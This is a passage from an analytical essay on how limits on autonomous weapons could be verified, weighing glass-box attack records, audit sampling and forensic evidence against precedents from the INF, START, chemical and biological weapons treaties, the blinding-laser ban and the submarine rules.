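A dishonest army could exploit this confusion. If 30 of its 100 attacks in a jammed area left no identifier in the drones' boxes, it could blame the jamming for all 30, and auditors would have only the consoles' records to check. Jamming can block the identifier because the console sends it after the attack. Sending it as part of the order would be better. If the drone also had a checkpoint, the short program that blocks unapproved instructions to the weapon, the checkpoint could reject any order without an identifier. An identifier in the drone's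 box would then show that the order had arrived before the weapon fired. Connecting the drone to the console by fibre-optic cable would also prevent jamming from blocking the identifier.

The scheme could also serve a weaker rule that lets people exercise control before launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reads the expert group's September report as allowing roughly this, and warns that once jamming cuts off a drone, only what its operators entered before launch can make them liable. A glass box could record those entries, including the category of target, the search area and the time limit. For the attack on Zaporizhzhia, such a record might show who had entered the gas station as a destination and whether anyone had asked what it was used for. Apparently nobody made a decision about the three people who died, so the record could not contain one.

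### How many records to examine

Suppose an army recorded 100,000 attacks in a year and 1% of them broke the rule. Auditors who drew 300 records at random would have about a 95% chance of drawing at least one breach, because the chance that all 300 were clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The total number of attacks hardly matters, so 300 audits would work about as well for a million attacks.

However, an auditor can examine a breach and not recognise it, for instance because a video doesn't show whether the operator was thinking. If auditors recognise only half of the breaches they examine, the chance of finding one falls to 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. They would need about 600 audits to raise it back to 95%.

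| Share of attacks that broke the rule | Chance that 300 audits find a breach, if auditors recognise all | If they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 95% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 1.5% |

Random audits are therefore good at exposing habitual violations but poor at finding isolated ones. That may be enough to meet Nitze's standard, which requires a state to catch militarily significant violations in time to respond, if the audits happen soon enough. They would probably miss ten breaches in 100,000 attacks, although each could have killed a family. To find those breaches, the organisation would need to request particular records after a complaint.

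Missing records are harder to deal with. Control stations near a front get shelled, so an honest army might lose 1% of its records. Auditors who asked for 300 records would find about three missing, whether the army had lost that 1% to shelling or deleted the 1% that showed breaches. The treaty could require a second, encrypted copy in another place, perhaps with the treaty organisation. An army that lost both the original and the key to the copy would then have to explain why.

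All these figures apply only to recorded attacks. An army that kept its autonomous drones off the register could pass every audit.

### A design without a prototype

Gubrud presented the scheme to the United Nations' Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters in 2014. Ten years later, Altmann wrote that it still needed research, development and testing, beginning with simulations, and a systematic study of how a state might cheat. As of late 2026, there is no public sign of a prototype, a field trial or a government's reply to the proposal.

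Official documents have addressed related issues, but they haven't taken up the idea of checking after an attack that a human made the decision. Altmann quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for technical means to verify it. The December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS would require states to have effective internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents. It wouldn't require them to record attacks, and without a record, an internal investigation depends on what the operator remembers or admits.

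Altmann thinks the main problem is political will rather than technology, since armed forces already record their remote attacks and hashing software is in everyday use. He is probably right about the electronics, but he underrates the work needed to prevent cheating. The design of a glass box is public, so a hostile state's engineers would have years to study it, and no one has published results from trying to defeat one.

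Governments could start without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a state might voluntarily give hashes of its recordings to a trusted intermediary, who could later confirm that a recording was authentic. A state that expects accusations about its drones would find this somewhat useful, even if its rival refused to do the same. But it could release only the recordings that made it look good, so an outsider would learn much less than from a random audit.

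### Too fast or too many for people

Without such records, other states have to rely on what they can observe. Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, argues that arms control for autonomous weapons should focus less on production and more on what happens in combat. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and special plants, but hobbyists at home have built paintball guns that find and shoot targets by themselves.

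Reaction speed is one clue to whether a person directed an attack. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal and longer to judge a target, and the radio link adds a further delay. If drones repeatedly turn towards trucks a tenth of a second after the trucks leave a forest, people are not directing them. However, the observer has to know when each truck became visible to the drone, and a drone that swerves this quickly to avoid gunfire may only be protecting itself. Programmers could also disguise an autonomous drone by making it wait five seconds before each attack, but it would then lose the speed that makes autonomy attractive.

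The number of attacks can be more revealing. Suppose drones hit 200 separate trucks in one minute, and a person needs 20 seconds to decide on each one. One operator can make three decisions in a minute, so 200 attacks need at least 67 operators. If the other side detected only 20 control stations with one operator each, those operators could have decided on at most 60 of the trucks. Altmann mentions a similar sign, a swarm that splits into so many independent groups that the attacker would need an unrealistic number of operators.

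However, this inference assumes that people made the decisions in the same minute as the attacks. Twenty operators could choose all 200 trucks in three minutes and 20 seconds, and the drones could then wait and strike together. If the trucks had stood in the same place overnight, a planner could have entered their coordinates the day before. Kallenborn acknowledges that drones on preprogrammed GPS routes can look like a coordinated swarm, even though their software does not select targets.

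Group approvals weaken the inference too. If approving a convoy of five trucks counts as one decision, 200 attacks take 40 decisions, and 14 operators are enough. Gubrud and Altmann criticised the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy for this ambiguity. The directive counts choosing "a specific group of targets" as target selection, but doesn't specify whether an operator with only one group on the screen can simply say "go".

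Türkiye left even more room in its statement on the expert group's final report. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye understands one of the control measures as allowing autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand. On a broad reading, one officer could authorise all 200 attacks at once, in advance.

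The 20 seconds is also an assumption. If operators spent two seconds on each truck, seven of them could approve all 200 attacks within the minute. Investigators might call that rubber-stamping, but they could no longer say that people couldn't have ordered the attacks.

The most convincing evidence that software chose the targets would be a response to something nobody could have planned for, and Kallenborn thinks such adaptation may be informative. Suppose the trucks scatter after the first explosion. A drone that chases one of them proves little, because last-mile guidance can follow a truck that an operator chose earlier. But suppose 30 drones find that other drones have already destroyed their targets, and within two seconds all 30 turn to new trucks, each to a different one. If there are only 20 operators, software almost certainly chose the new targets.

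### Wreckage and intelligence

A recovered drone may contain flight logs, altitude data, pictures and video. If the drone seems unable to receive commands, Kallenborn considers that strong evidence of autonomy, though a drone sent to preset coordinates would look the same.

Kallenborn also writes that the absence of an AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous, which seems too confident. Mittelsteadt warned that small autonomous drones may run on ordinary processors, and the home-made paintball guns suggest that simple targeting takes fairly little equipment.

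An army that uses many autonomous drones will find it hard to stop the enemy from recovering some of them. Meduza reports that some of the Russian drones sent to Zaporizhzhia failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. Suppose each attack uses one drone, which has a 5% chance of coming down intact enough for investigators to analyze. After a hundred attacks, the chance that they have at least one such wreck is over 99%. They could learn from it what this type of drone can do, but for any of the other 99 attacks, it would be weaker evidence than a wreck from that attack.

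Encryption and self-destruct charges would reduce those chances, and Russia is unlikely to leave its modules unencrypted forever. Investigators also lack reference data for military drones, though they have it for common commercial ones. *Drone Forensics*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, warns that custom or heavily modified drones are harder to examine, and that 3D printing and easily available parts help people build them.

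Parts can help date a weapon. The Insider reports that markings on the Nvidia module in a Russian S-71M missile show the module was made in March 2025, so Russia cannot have finished that missile earlier.

One side in the war usually supplies the wreckage, and the other side will say that its enemy planted the evidence. Hashes could help here too. Suppose Ukrainian investigators copied a drone's memory in front of a neutral witness on the day they found it and gave the copy's hash to a third party. Russia could not then plausibly claim that the investigators had added a list of targets months later, but it could still claim that they had added the list before the witness arrived.

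Kallenborn's last source of evidence is intelligence, such as intercepted orders or conversations about plans to use autonomous weapons. An army also has to write instructions for such drones and train soldiers to launch them, so a secret fleet would produce many documents and involve many people. Public statements mostly reveal what weapons can do. After the UN panel's report on Libya, the head of Türkiye's defence industry agency denied that the Kargu-2 had attacked without an operator, but acknowledged that Turkish weapons could have the technology to do so.

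A company that supplies AI may also hold useful records. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of its AI model Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, including for developing conventional weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* says that the Russian cases included freelancers working on an autonomous swarm of kamikaze drones. This is evidence that people in Russia were trying to build such a swarm, but not that the Russian army ever flew one. Developers who ran a downloadable model on their own computers would have left no records with a supplier.

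The best proof that no operator approved an attack might be an intercepted order telling a unit to launch its drones with the radios removed. A state with such an intercept might refuse to publish it, because the enemy would then change its codes. Under the glass-box scheme, the state could still use the intercept to decide which attack to challenge, and ask for the sealed record without explaining why.

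## Treaties that inspected weapons without exposing their secrets

Nobody has tried the glass box, but the United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's nuclear missiles in 1988 without either learning how the other's warheads worked. Their negotiators had to deal with missiles that looked alike, warheads hidden under nose cones, and encrypted test data.

### Neutrons through a closed canister

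The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads. The treaty didn't cover the newer SS-25, which had one warhead and a range of 10,500 kilometres. The SS-25 travelled on a truck in a sealed canister, and the Soviet Union planned to put SS-25s into some of its old SS-20 bases. American negotiators worried that the canisters could hide SS-20s.

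Inspectors identified the missile inside a canister by measuring neutrons, because opening every canister would have shown the Americans a modern missile that the treaty allowed. The plutonium in a warhead constantly emits neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured radiation from missiles at two Soviet bases, one with SS-20s and one with SS-25s. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks for later inspections. At those inspections, the team measured each canister from outside, and the Soviets had to open any canister whose reading was not within 50% of the benchmark. The inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened, whatever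 the readings were.

Suppose the benchmark for an SS-25 was 100 neutrons a minute, and anything from 50 to 150 passed. If an SS-20's three warheads gave three times the reading, it would register about 300. A crude test could therefore tell the two missiles apart while revealing little about the warhead's design. The random opening was a weak check by itself, since it had only a one in nine chance of finding a single SS-20 hidden among nine canisters. But it could expose an SS-20 that was shielded well enough to pass the neutron test.

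The treaty's inspection rules also prevented inspectors from using the detector to spy. The hosts examined the inspectors' equipment when it arrived, and the two sides stored it behind a double lock. On these visits only the hosts could take photographs, at the inspectors' request. American inspectors who kept a permanent watch at the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk could weigh and measure the canisters that came out, but could look inside only eight a year.

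*Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, notes that the neutron measurement was the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons. According to Sandia Lab News, inspectors under the later strategic arms treaties START and New START used the same detector to confirm that objects their hosts called non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear.

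The closest equivalent for an autonomous weapon is probably Mittelsteadt's proposed sensor, which would be trained on the electromagnetic emissions of approved code. Inspectors could record a benchmark during a supervised flight, while the drone waited for an order, and compare emissions from later flights with it. Plutonium emits neutrons for thousands of years whether or not anyone is using the missile, but a drone in a warehouse emits nothing, and its autonomous mode is only a file until somebody runs it. The supervised and autonomous modes may also differ by only a line or two of code, a much smaller difference than that between one warhead and three.

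Wiring would be easier to inspect. If a drone had a separate checkpoint for orders to fire, an X-ray might show whether a second wire bypassed it by running from the recognition computer to the detonator, and the inspector wouldn't have to read either chip. The X-ray would not show what code the checkpoint was running.

### Counting a missile by its type

Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't see how many warheads each missile carries, and a crew can add more. The *SALT II Treaty*, which Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna in 1979, therefore counted launchers by type. If a state had tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, whatever it actually carried.

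START I, signed in 1991, assigned each type of missile a number of warheads. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, an American commentary on START I, explains that the "warheads" counted toward the treaty's limit of 6,000 were units of account, not physical objects. The Soviet Union's 308 heavy missiles counted as 3,080 warheads, ten each, even if some carried fewer. A launcher counted as loaded even when it was empty. Neither state could test or deploy a missile with more warheads than the number assigned to its type.

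A state could have tried to cheat by testing a large new missile with only one or two warheads, so that it would be counted as carrying few. To prevent this, START I set a minimum based on *throw-weight*, roughly the load a missile can carry to its target. The minimum was 40% of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead the state had tested on that missile, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a 100-kilogram warhead would count as at least four warheads (440/100 = 4.4). If a missile made the maneuvers for releasing a warhead during a test, that counted as a warhead even if none was released.

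States could also lower the number of warheads assigned to some existing missiles by removing warheads. If they removed more than two from each missile, they generally had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and install a new one, which made it harder to put the warheads back. The counting rule reduced the need to open missiles, but inspectors could still check some to confirm that they carried no more than the assigned number.

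The treaty's rules for bombers deliberately undercounted their weapons. The first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, although the treaty allowed them to carry twenty. This left up to 1,500 American weapons uncounted, and a similar rule left out up to 1,440 Soviet weapons. Both sides could accept such large errors because they knew about them and the errors were nearly equal.

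A rule of this kind for drones would count every drone of a type as autonomous once its owner had tested one that attacked without an order. In the example of a thousand identical drones in a hangar and a treaty limit of two hundred, all thousand would count, whatever software they were running, so a secret update would not let the owner exceed the limit. To keep more drones, the owner would have to build remotely operated ones that inspectors could tell apart from the autonomous type, perhaps with no computer able to recognize targets. START I required a similar distinction between bombers. Those that carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles had to look different from those that didn't, and the two groups had to use separate bases.

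The main drawback is that many remotely operated drones need an onboard computer for last-mile guidance. Countries that build drones by the million, such as Russia and Ukraine, would have to give up that guidance on most of them or negotiate a limit so high that it hardly restricted anyone. START I allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers, which take years to develop, but a drone workshop can produce a new type in weeks, and the other side may never see it tested.

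A counting rule also does nothing to keep people in control of the drones a state is allowed to have. It might even weaken that control, because if a drone counts as autonomous however its owner uses it, the owner gives up nothing under the treaty by switching it to autonomous mode.

Counting weapons by type is least useful when nearly all of them are the same type. Perkovich writes in *No Losers*, an essay on the future of nuclear arms control, that attempts to limit nuclear weapons with ranges below 500 kilometres made no progress, partly because nobody could verify whether aircraft fighting at that range carried nuclear or conventional weapons. In this respect, drones are more like those aircraft than like long-range missiles.

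### Missile tests that the other side could read

During a test flight, a missile measures its acceleration, fuel flow and other quantities and radios these measurements, called *telemetry*, to engineers on the ground. A rival with antennas on ships or aircraft can record the broadcast and work out the missile's throw-weight and how many warheads it released, the two facts that START I's counting rules depended on. Encrypting the broadcast would have made this much harder.

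SALT II had prohibited encrypting telemetry only when it impeded verification, and the two governments were left to argue about when it did. START I required each state to broadcast all the telemetry from each test flight, without encryption, jamming or a narrow beam that only its own antennas could receive. Each also had to send the other recordings of the flight.

The treaty set thorough rules for sharing telemetry. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the tapes had to arrive within 50 days, with a description of how the data were arranged and encoded. A state that received a bad copy had 45 days to complain, and the sender then had 30 days to explain the fault or, if possible, replace the tape. If the recipient had no machine that could play the tapes, the sender had to give it a chance to acquire one.

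The negotiators still let each side keep some secrets. The state testing a missile decided what to measure. It had to explain which numbers represented acceleration, the separation of the missile's stages and the release of warheads, but it didn't have to identify all the other measurements on the tape. It could encrypt or withhold some data in up to eleven tests a year, under strict conditions. For example, it could encrypt measurements from the front section of certain missiles once that section had separated, but it could never encrypt data about how the stages worked.

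START I is the best precedent for a rule that restricts secrecy. Under it, rivals accepted a duty to share sensitive technical information about weapons far more valuable than drones, when each received the same from the other and the information was tied to a specific limit.

A similar rule for drones could require each test flight to broadcast a short log of when an order arrived, when the checkpoint armed the detonator and when the dummy charge went off. The camera pictures and the network's calculations would remain secret. If the detonator armed before any order arrived, the log would show it. Encrypting the log would also be a violation, and it would be much easier to prove than a drone's autonomy.

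The weakness is that nobody could check the log independently. An intercontinental missile test, by contrast, is hard to hide, and the other side could record the broadcast itself and compare it with the tape. The American commentary mentions one gap in this check. Hot gas blocks a warhead's radio as it re-enters the atmosphere, so the warhead has to store its measurements. Where possible, a state that used this exception had to broadcast measurements from before and after the blackout, which helped its rival judge whether the tape was authentic.

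An army can test a drone inside a hall, or run its software in a simulator without flying it. It could share a hundred logs that show no violation and hide the test that would reveal one. A treaty could allow tests only at declared ranges, where the other side had its own receivers, and treat any test elsewhere as a breach. That would make secret preparations riskier, but it wouldn't stop an army from changing the software after the last declared test.

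START I also covered at most a few dozen flights a year, while drone makers may fly that many in a morning. Even for missiles, the United States and Russia later became less keen on the exchange, and New START limited it to five launches a year for each side.

### Chemical plants and the right to demand an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, covers technology that civilian industry uses widely. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make some inks and also mustard gas. The treaty bans chemical weapons and combines three ways of checking that states have none.

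States first *declare* their chemical weapons, the plants that made them and the civilian plants that handle certain listed chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then make *routine inspections* of declared sites. A government that suspects another of hiding something can request a *challenge inspection* at any site on that country's territory, declared or not. The accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

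Governments accepted this partly because of *managed access*, which lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and limit the analysis of samples to checking for the listed chemicals or their traces. The host must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means about anything it has covered. If there are too many buildings to open, the inspectors may choose some at random. A company could therefore show that it was not making nerve gas while keeping the recipe for its new pesticide secret.

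Routine verification has a strong record. By July 2023, the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemicals. But by 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection, despite repeated accusations of cheating and the chemical attacks in Syria. Inspectors have practised the procedure only in exercises.

Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. They may have to reveal how they know about the site, the inspectors may find nothing, and the accused government may demand an inspection in return. The right to request one could still deter some cheating, but there is no good way to measure that. There is also no evidence of how well managed access would work against a host with something to hide.

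In the INF Treaty's first three years, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year without accusing the other of a violation, and both used all 60. A treaty on autonomous weapons would do better to give each state a yearly quota of such inspections than to rely on inspections that require an accusation.

In other respects the convention fits autonomous weapons quite well. States could declare each type of drone and its modes, inspectors could visit declared units, and managed access could keep the recognition network covered while they examined the checkpoint. However, the convention lets the host cover computers and log off computer systems. In a chemical plant this protects secrets that have little to do with the inspection, but a drone's computer contains the evidence inspectors need, so negotiators would have to specify exactly which parts the host could not switch off.

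The other difficulty is that inspectors may arrive too late. The host of a challenge inspection can delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country. Nerve agents and their breakdown products can remain in pipes and soil for much longer, so a hurried clean-up may fail. But a drone's owner could replace forbidden software in minutes, and if the owner also replaced the memory chip, a forensic examination might find nothing.

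A checkpoint built as a separate piece of hardware would help only if inspectors came quickly. At half an hour per drone, a hundred technicians at a time, working in shifts, could restore 10,000 drones in 50 hours, less than half the time the host is allowed. The INF Treaty gave hosts nine hours to bring inspectors to a site after the inspectors named it. In that time the technicians could restore only 1,800 drones, and inspectors could find the other 8,200 unrestored.

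### Recognizing a warhead without learning its design

Neither the INF Treaty nor START required inspectors to confirm that an object was a genuine nuclear warhead. A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would need this check, because a state could hand over fakes and keep the real ones. Detailed radiation measurements can distinguish real warheads from fakes, but they also reveal the warhead's design.

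One solution is an *information barrier*, a sealed device that takes the detailed measurement, compares it with a stored standard and shows only a green or a red light. The host fears that the device secretly keeps the measurement, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green. Both sides therefore have to examine its electronics before they use it, and neither can take it away alone afterwards.

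Another solution is to avoid recording the secret. The *zero-knowledge* method, which physicists have adapted from cryptography, compares an object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Suppose neutrons sent through the genuine warhead would leave 30 marks on one detector behind it and 70 on another. Before the measurement, the host secretly puts 70 marks on the first detector and 30 on the second. If the object matches, both detectors end up with 100 marks, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead. If a fake adds 50 marks to the first detector instead of 30, that detector shows 120.

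The host could try to cheat by preparing the detectors to match the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides which goes behind the genuine warhead and which behind the object under test. A set prepared for the fake has a 50% chance of ending up behind the genuine warhead, where it gives the wrong total. After five rounds, the host's chance of escaping discovery is 1/32, or about 3%.

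In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues at Princeton demonstrated the comparison using arrangements of metal cubes in place of warheads. Their system could confirm that two objects matched without revealing their shape or composition, and it detected when objects differed. This laboratory test is good evidence that the physics works, but it doesn't show that two hostile governments would agree on the equipment or on which warhead was genuine to begin with.

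It is easier to show that an object is *not* a warhead, because an ordinary object has no nuclear secrets to protect. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports on an exercise at a site in Switzerland, based on a hypothetical agreement to remove all nuclear weapons from storage sites near certain military bases. Inspectors had satellite images of the Swiss site and borrowed their procedures from New START and the treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe.

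*Neutron and Gamma Measurements During a Verification Exercise in Switzerland* (2023) quotes New START's test, which counted an object as non-nuclear if its average neutron reading was no higher than an agreed comparison number. Uranium emits far fewer neutrons than plutonium, so a neutron reading alone could miss a uranium weapon. The Swiss exercise therefore added gamma-ray measurements with a caesium source to confirm that no uranium was present. The teams carried out these checks on real containers at a real site, which shows that the procedure is practical, although the hosts were cooperative and had no weapons to hide.

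Some of these methods suit software even better than warheads. Cryptographers invented zero-knowledge proofs for data, so an owner could in principle prove that a checkpoint's code never arms the detonator without a signed order, without revealing the code. A sealed computer could also run the recognition network on test pictures and display only whether the network passed.

But such a proof would apply to a file, and the inspector would still have to know that the drone was running that file. With a warhead, the inspector measures the physical object itself and, once it passes, can seal its container so that it will be the same warhead a year later. A drone could be running different software within hours of passing the test.

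A related problem is that software is easy to copy. The United States and the Soviet Union had eliminated all their declared INF missiles by the end of May 1991, and replacing them would have required factories, which inspectors were watching. If a state deleted its autonomous targeting software in front of inspectors, it could restore the software to its whole fleet from a copy on a memory card. A treaty could require states to destroy drones or launchers, but it would be almost impossible for inspectors to check that a state had destroyed its software.

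The Swiss approach suggests checking for what a drone lacks. If a remotely operated drone has only a radio, motors and a very simple controller, its owner can let inspectors examine all of it to confirm that it doesn't have the memory or processing power to recognize a truck. This works less well for a drone with a powerful general-purpose chip, because targeting software could be installed after the inspection. Perkovich is more pessimistic, and thinks AI and small weapons such as drones are extremely difficult, if not impossible, to verify by means that adversaries would tolerate. This seems right for drones in general, but too sweeping for a simple drone that its owner designed for inspection.

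### What remained after February 2026

START I expired in December 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* records that the United States and Russia signed New START four months later. The new treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and continued the inspections and data exchanges. It also required a unique identification number on every long-range missile, whereas START I had required one only on missiles for mobile launchers. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

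Most of the inspection system had already stopped working. The two countries halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and the exchange of data soon ended too. The neutron detectors still worked, but inspectors could no longer take them to the missiles.

After New START expired, the two countries had no treaty limit on their long-range nuclear weapons and no right to inspect each other's. They could still watch each other with satellites, but they had lost the treaty's ban on interfering with those satellites or hiding missiles from them. Two older, legally separate agreements did not expire with it. One, from 1988, provides for advance notice of ballistic missile launches, and the other, from 1989, provides for notice of one major exercise a year involving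 heavy bombers, but neither lets anyone examine a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspectorate were unaffected.

Perkovich lists proposals for replacing parts of the lost system without a treaty. Vince Manzo, for example, suggests that the two governments tell each other twice a year how many missiles, launchers and warheads they have deployed and at which bases, and give each other confidential briefings on new weapons. Without inspections, neither could confirm the other's figures directly, but it could compare them with its satellite images. Satellite images could not be used to check a declaration about which software a country's drones were running.

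## Weapons limits agreed with little or no inspection

States have accepted many limits on weapons without any right to inspections. How well those limits held depended only partly on whether violations could be detected. The Soviet Union secretly broke a ban on biological weapons for most of two decades. A ban on blinding lasers has largely held since 1995 without inspections. Rules on submarine warfare collapsed in both world wars, though breaches were easy to see.

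### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Unlike the later Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no inspectorate. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in it, many of them for Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States couldn't prove otherwise. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik,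 who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

People exposed the programme, and a project to write targeting software would need far fewer of them. If each employee of a secret programme had a one in 300,000 chance of defecting in a given year, the chance of at least one defection within 15 years would be about 78% with 30,000 employees and about 0.15% with 30 engineers. An army would need many more people to test the drones and train their crews, so a leak is more likely at that stage.

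An unverified ban also favours the state better at keeping secrets. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, wrote in a 2021 paper for CSBA, an American defence think tank, that the difference between closed Soviet society and open American society had obstructed nuclear arms control from the start. Satellites eased that problem for missiles, but they could not show what a vaccine plant was growing in its tanks.

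### Why the United States rejected inspections in 2001

From 1995, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) negotiated a legally binding protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the convention. On 25 July 2001, Ambassador Donald Mahley told them that the United States would not support it. He said the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and business secrets at risk (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* reports that he gave the inspections "almost no chance of discovering anything useful".

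Inspection is technically difficult because a tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine one month and anthrax the next. According to an American official cited in Brugger's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*, a state could cheat by cleaning up before the inspectors arrived and giving a peaceful explanation for any equipment that also had a military use. A drone's owner could likewise describe its recognition network as an aid for the pilot.

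The monitoring trade-off was at its worst here, because the visits would have exposed secrets while detecting little. In a numerical example from Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections had to catch 40% of violations to remove the gain from cheating. If they caught only 5%, the expected gain would still be 8.75, compared with 10 if they caught nothing.

The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, replied that the protocol was never meant to detect violations with certainty. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. The critics were right that certainty is the wrong standard. Visits could have made cheating harder, since a plant expecting inspectors needs a cover story its staff can keep up. But Mahley's objection didn't depend on certainty. If visits rarely found anything, a clean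 report would have reassured other governments more than it should have. Visits could also have exposed the American biotechnology industry's many secrets. The talks might have failed even without the American decision, because several states were holding out for concessions that would have weakened the convention.

In 2022 the parties set up a working group that put verification back on the agenda. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That percentage makes agreement look closer than it is, because delegates can go back on the agreed paragraphs if the whole report fails, and they had put off some of the hardest disputes, such as the one over trade sanctions.

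The draft provides for another working group, which would discuss verification among other things. In August delegates were still arguing about what that group should cover and whether its proposals could be legally binding, a question the United States had raised. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft at earlier sessions. The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Even if the session succeeds, states will only have agreed to more talks about verification, and there will still be no inspectors.

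CBW Events also credits the convention with a major part in preventing the widely feared spread of biological weapons. This is plausible, though generals had their own reasons to do without them, since germs act slowly, spread unpredictably and can infect the army that releases them. The ban seems to have worked for the many states that had little use for such weapons, but it failed to restrain the Soviet Union, the rival that worried the United States most.

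### Blinding lasers

In the early 1990s, armies seemed close to fielding lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. The parties to the CCW banned them in 1995 in a protocol with no inspections. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a survey of past attempts to limit weapons, reports that many armies could build such lasers but none has fielded them.

One explanation is that armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, because they had substitutes that did nearly the same job. The lasers had some military value, and Scharre and Lamberth disagree that it was small, since a blinded soldier can't fight. But a soldier who has been shot usually can't fight either, and every army already had rifles. Armies could also keep *dazzlers*, lasers that blind people only temporarily.

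Public revulsion at blinding helped too, even though the law of war allows soldiers to kill the same enemies it forbids them to blind. But revulsion alone is a weak restraint. Nearly everyone found the bombing of civilians horrifying, and in September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all promised President Roosevelt not to do it. Within a year, British and German bombers were attacking each other's cities.

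The ban also draws a line that is clear in words but blurry in practice, because a laser's effect on the eye depends on its power, its distance and the length of exposure. A dazzler that is safe at 500 metres might blind someone at 20. The protocol therefore covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, and doesn't cover incidental blinding when an army uses a laser for another purpose. For outsiders, a designer's purpose is about as hard to see as a drone's software. The ban has held anyway, so the substitutes probably mattered more than the clarity of the line.

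All of these conditions were present at once, so one case isn't enough to separate their effects. It may also have helped that armies did not yet depend on blinding lasers, so few officers had a reason to defend them. Doctors' ability to find evidence of an attack by examining survivors' eyes may have helped too. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that the ban would not last if other military lasers began to blind many people by accident, because deliberate blinding would soon follow.

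### The submarine rules

Under the traditional law of the sea, a warship could attack an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship and get the crew to safety before sinking it. The London Protocol of 1936 confirmed that submarines had to follow the same rules. Other states could easily detect violations from survivors' accounts and radio calls from the sinking ship.

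But a submarine depends on staying hidden. If it surfaces to give a warning, even a merchant ship can ram or shell it. It also has no room for the crew it is supposed to rescue. If each warning carried a 5% risk of being sunk, a submarine would have about a 36% chance of surviving 20 warnings.

The problem was well known by 1936. German submarines mostly obeyed the older rules at the start of the First World War. Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913, and told their captains they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile. It also blockaded Germany. In February 1915 Germany responded by declaring the waters around the British Isles a war zone, where its submarines could sink merchant ships without warning. In May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. After American protests, Germany restrained its submarines for periods, until it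 declared unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917.

Much the same happened in the Second World War. On the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow the rules. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and their crews could now radio a submarine's position to British warships. Germany loosened its orders within weeks. The United States did not try to comply, and its navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

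These rules failed because obeying them could get a submarine's crew killed. Better verification could not have saved them, because everyone already knew that crews were breaking the rules.

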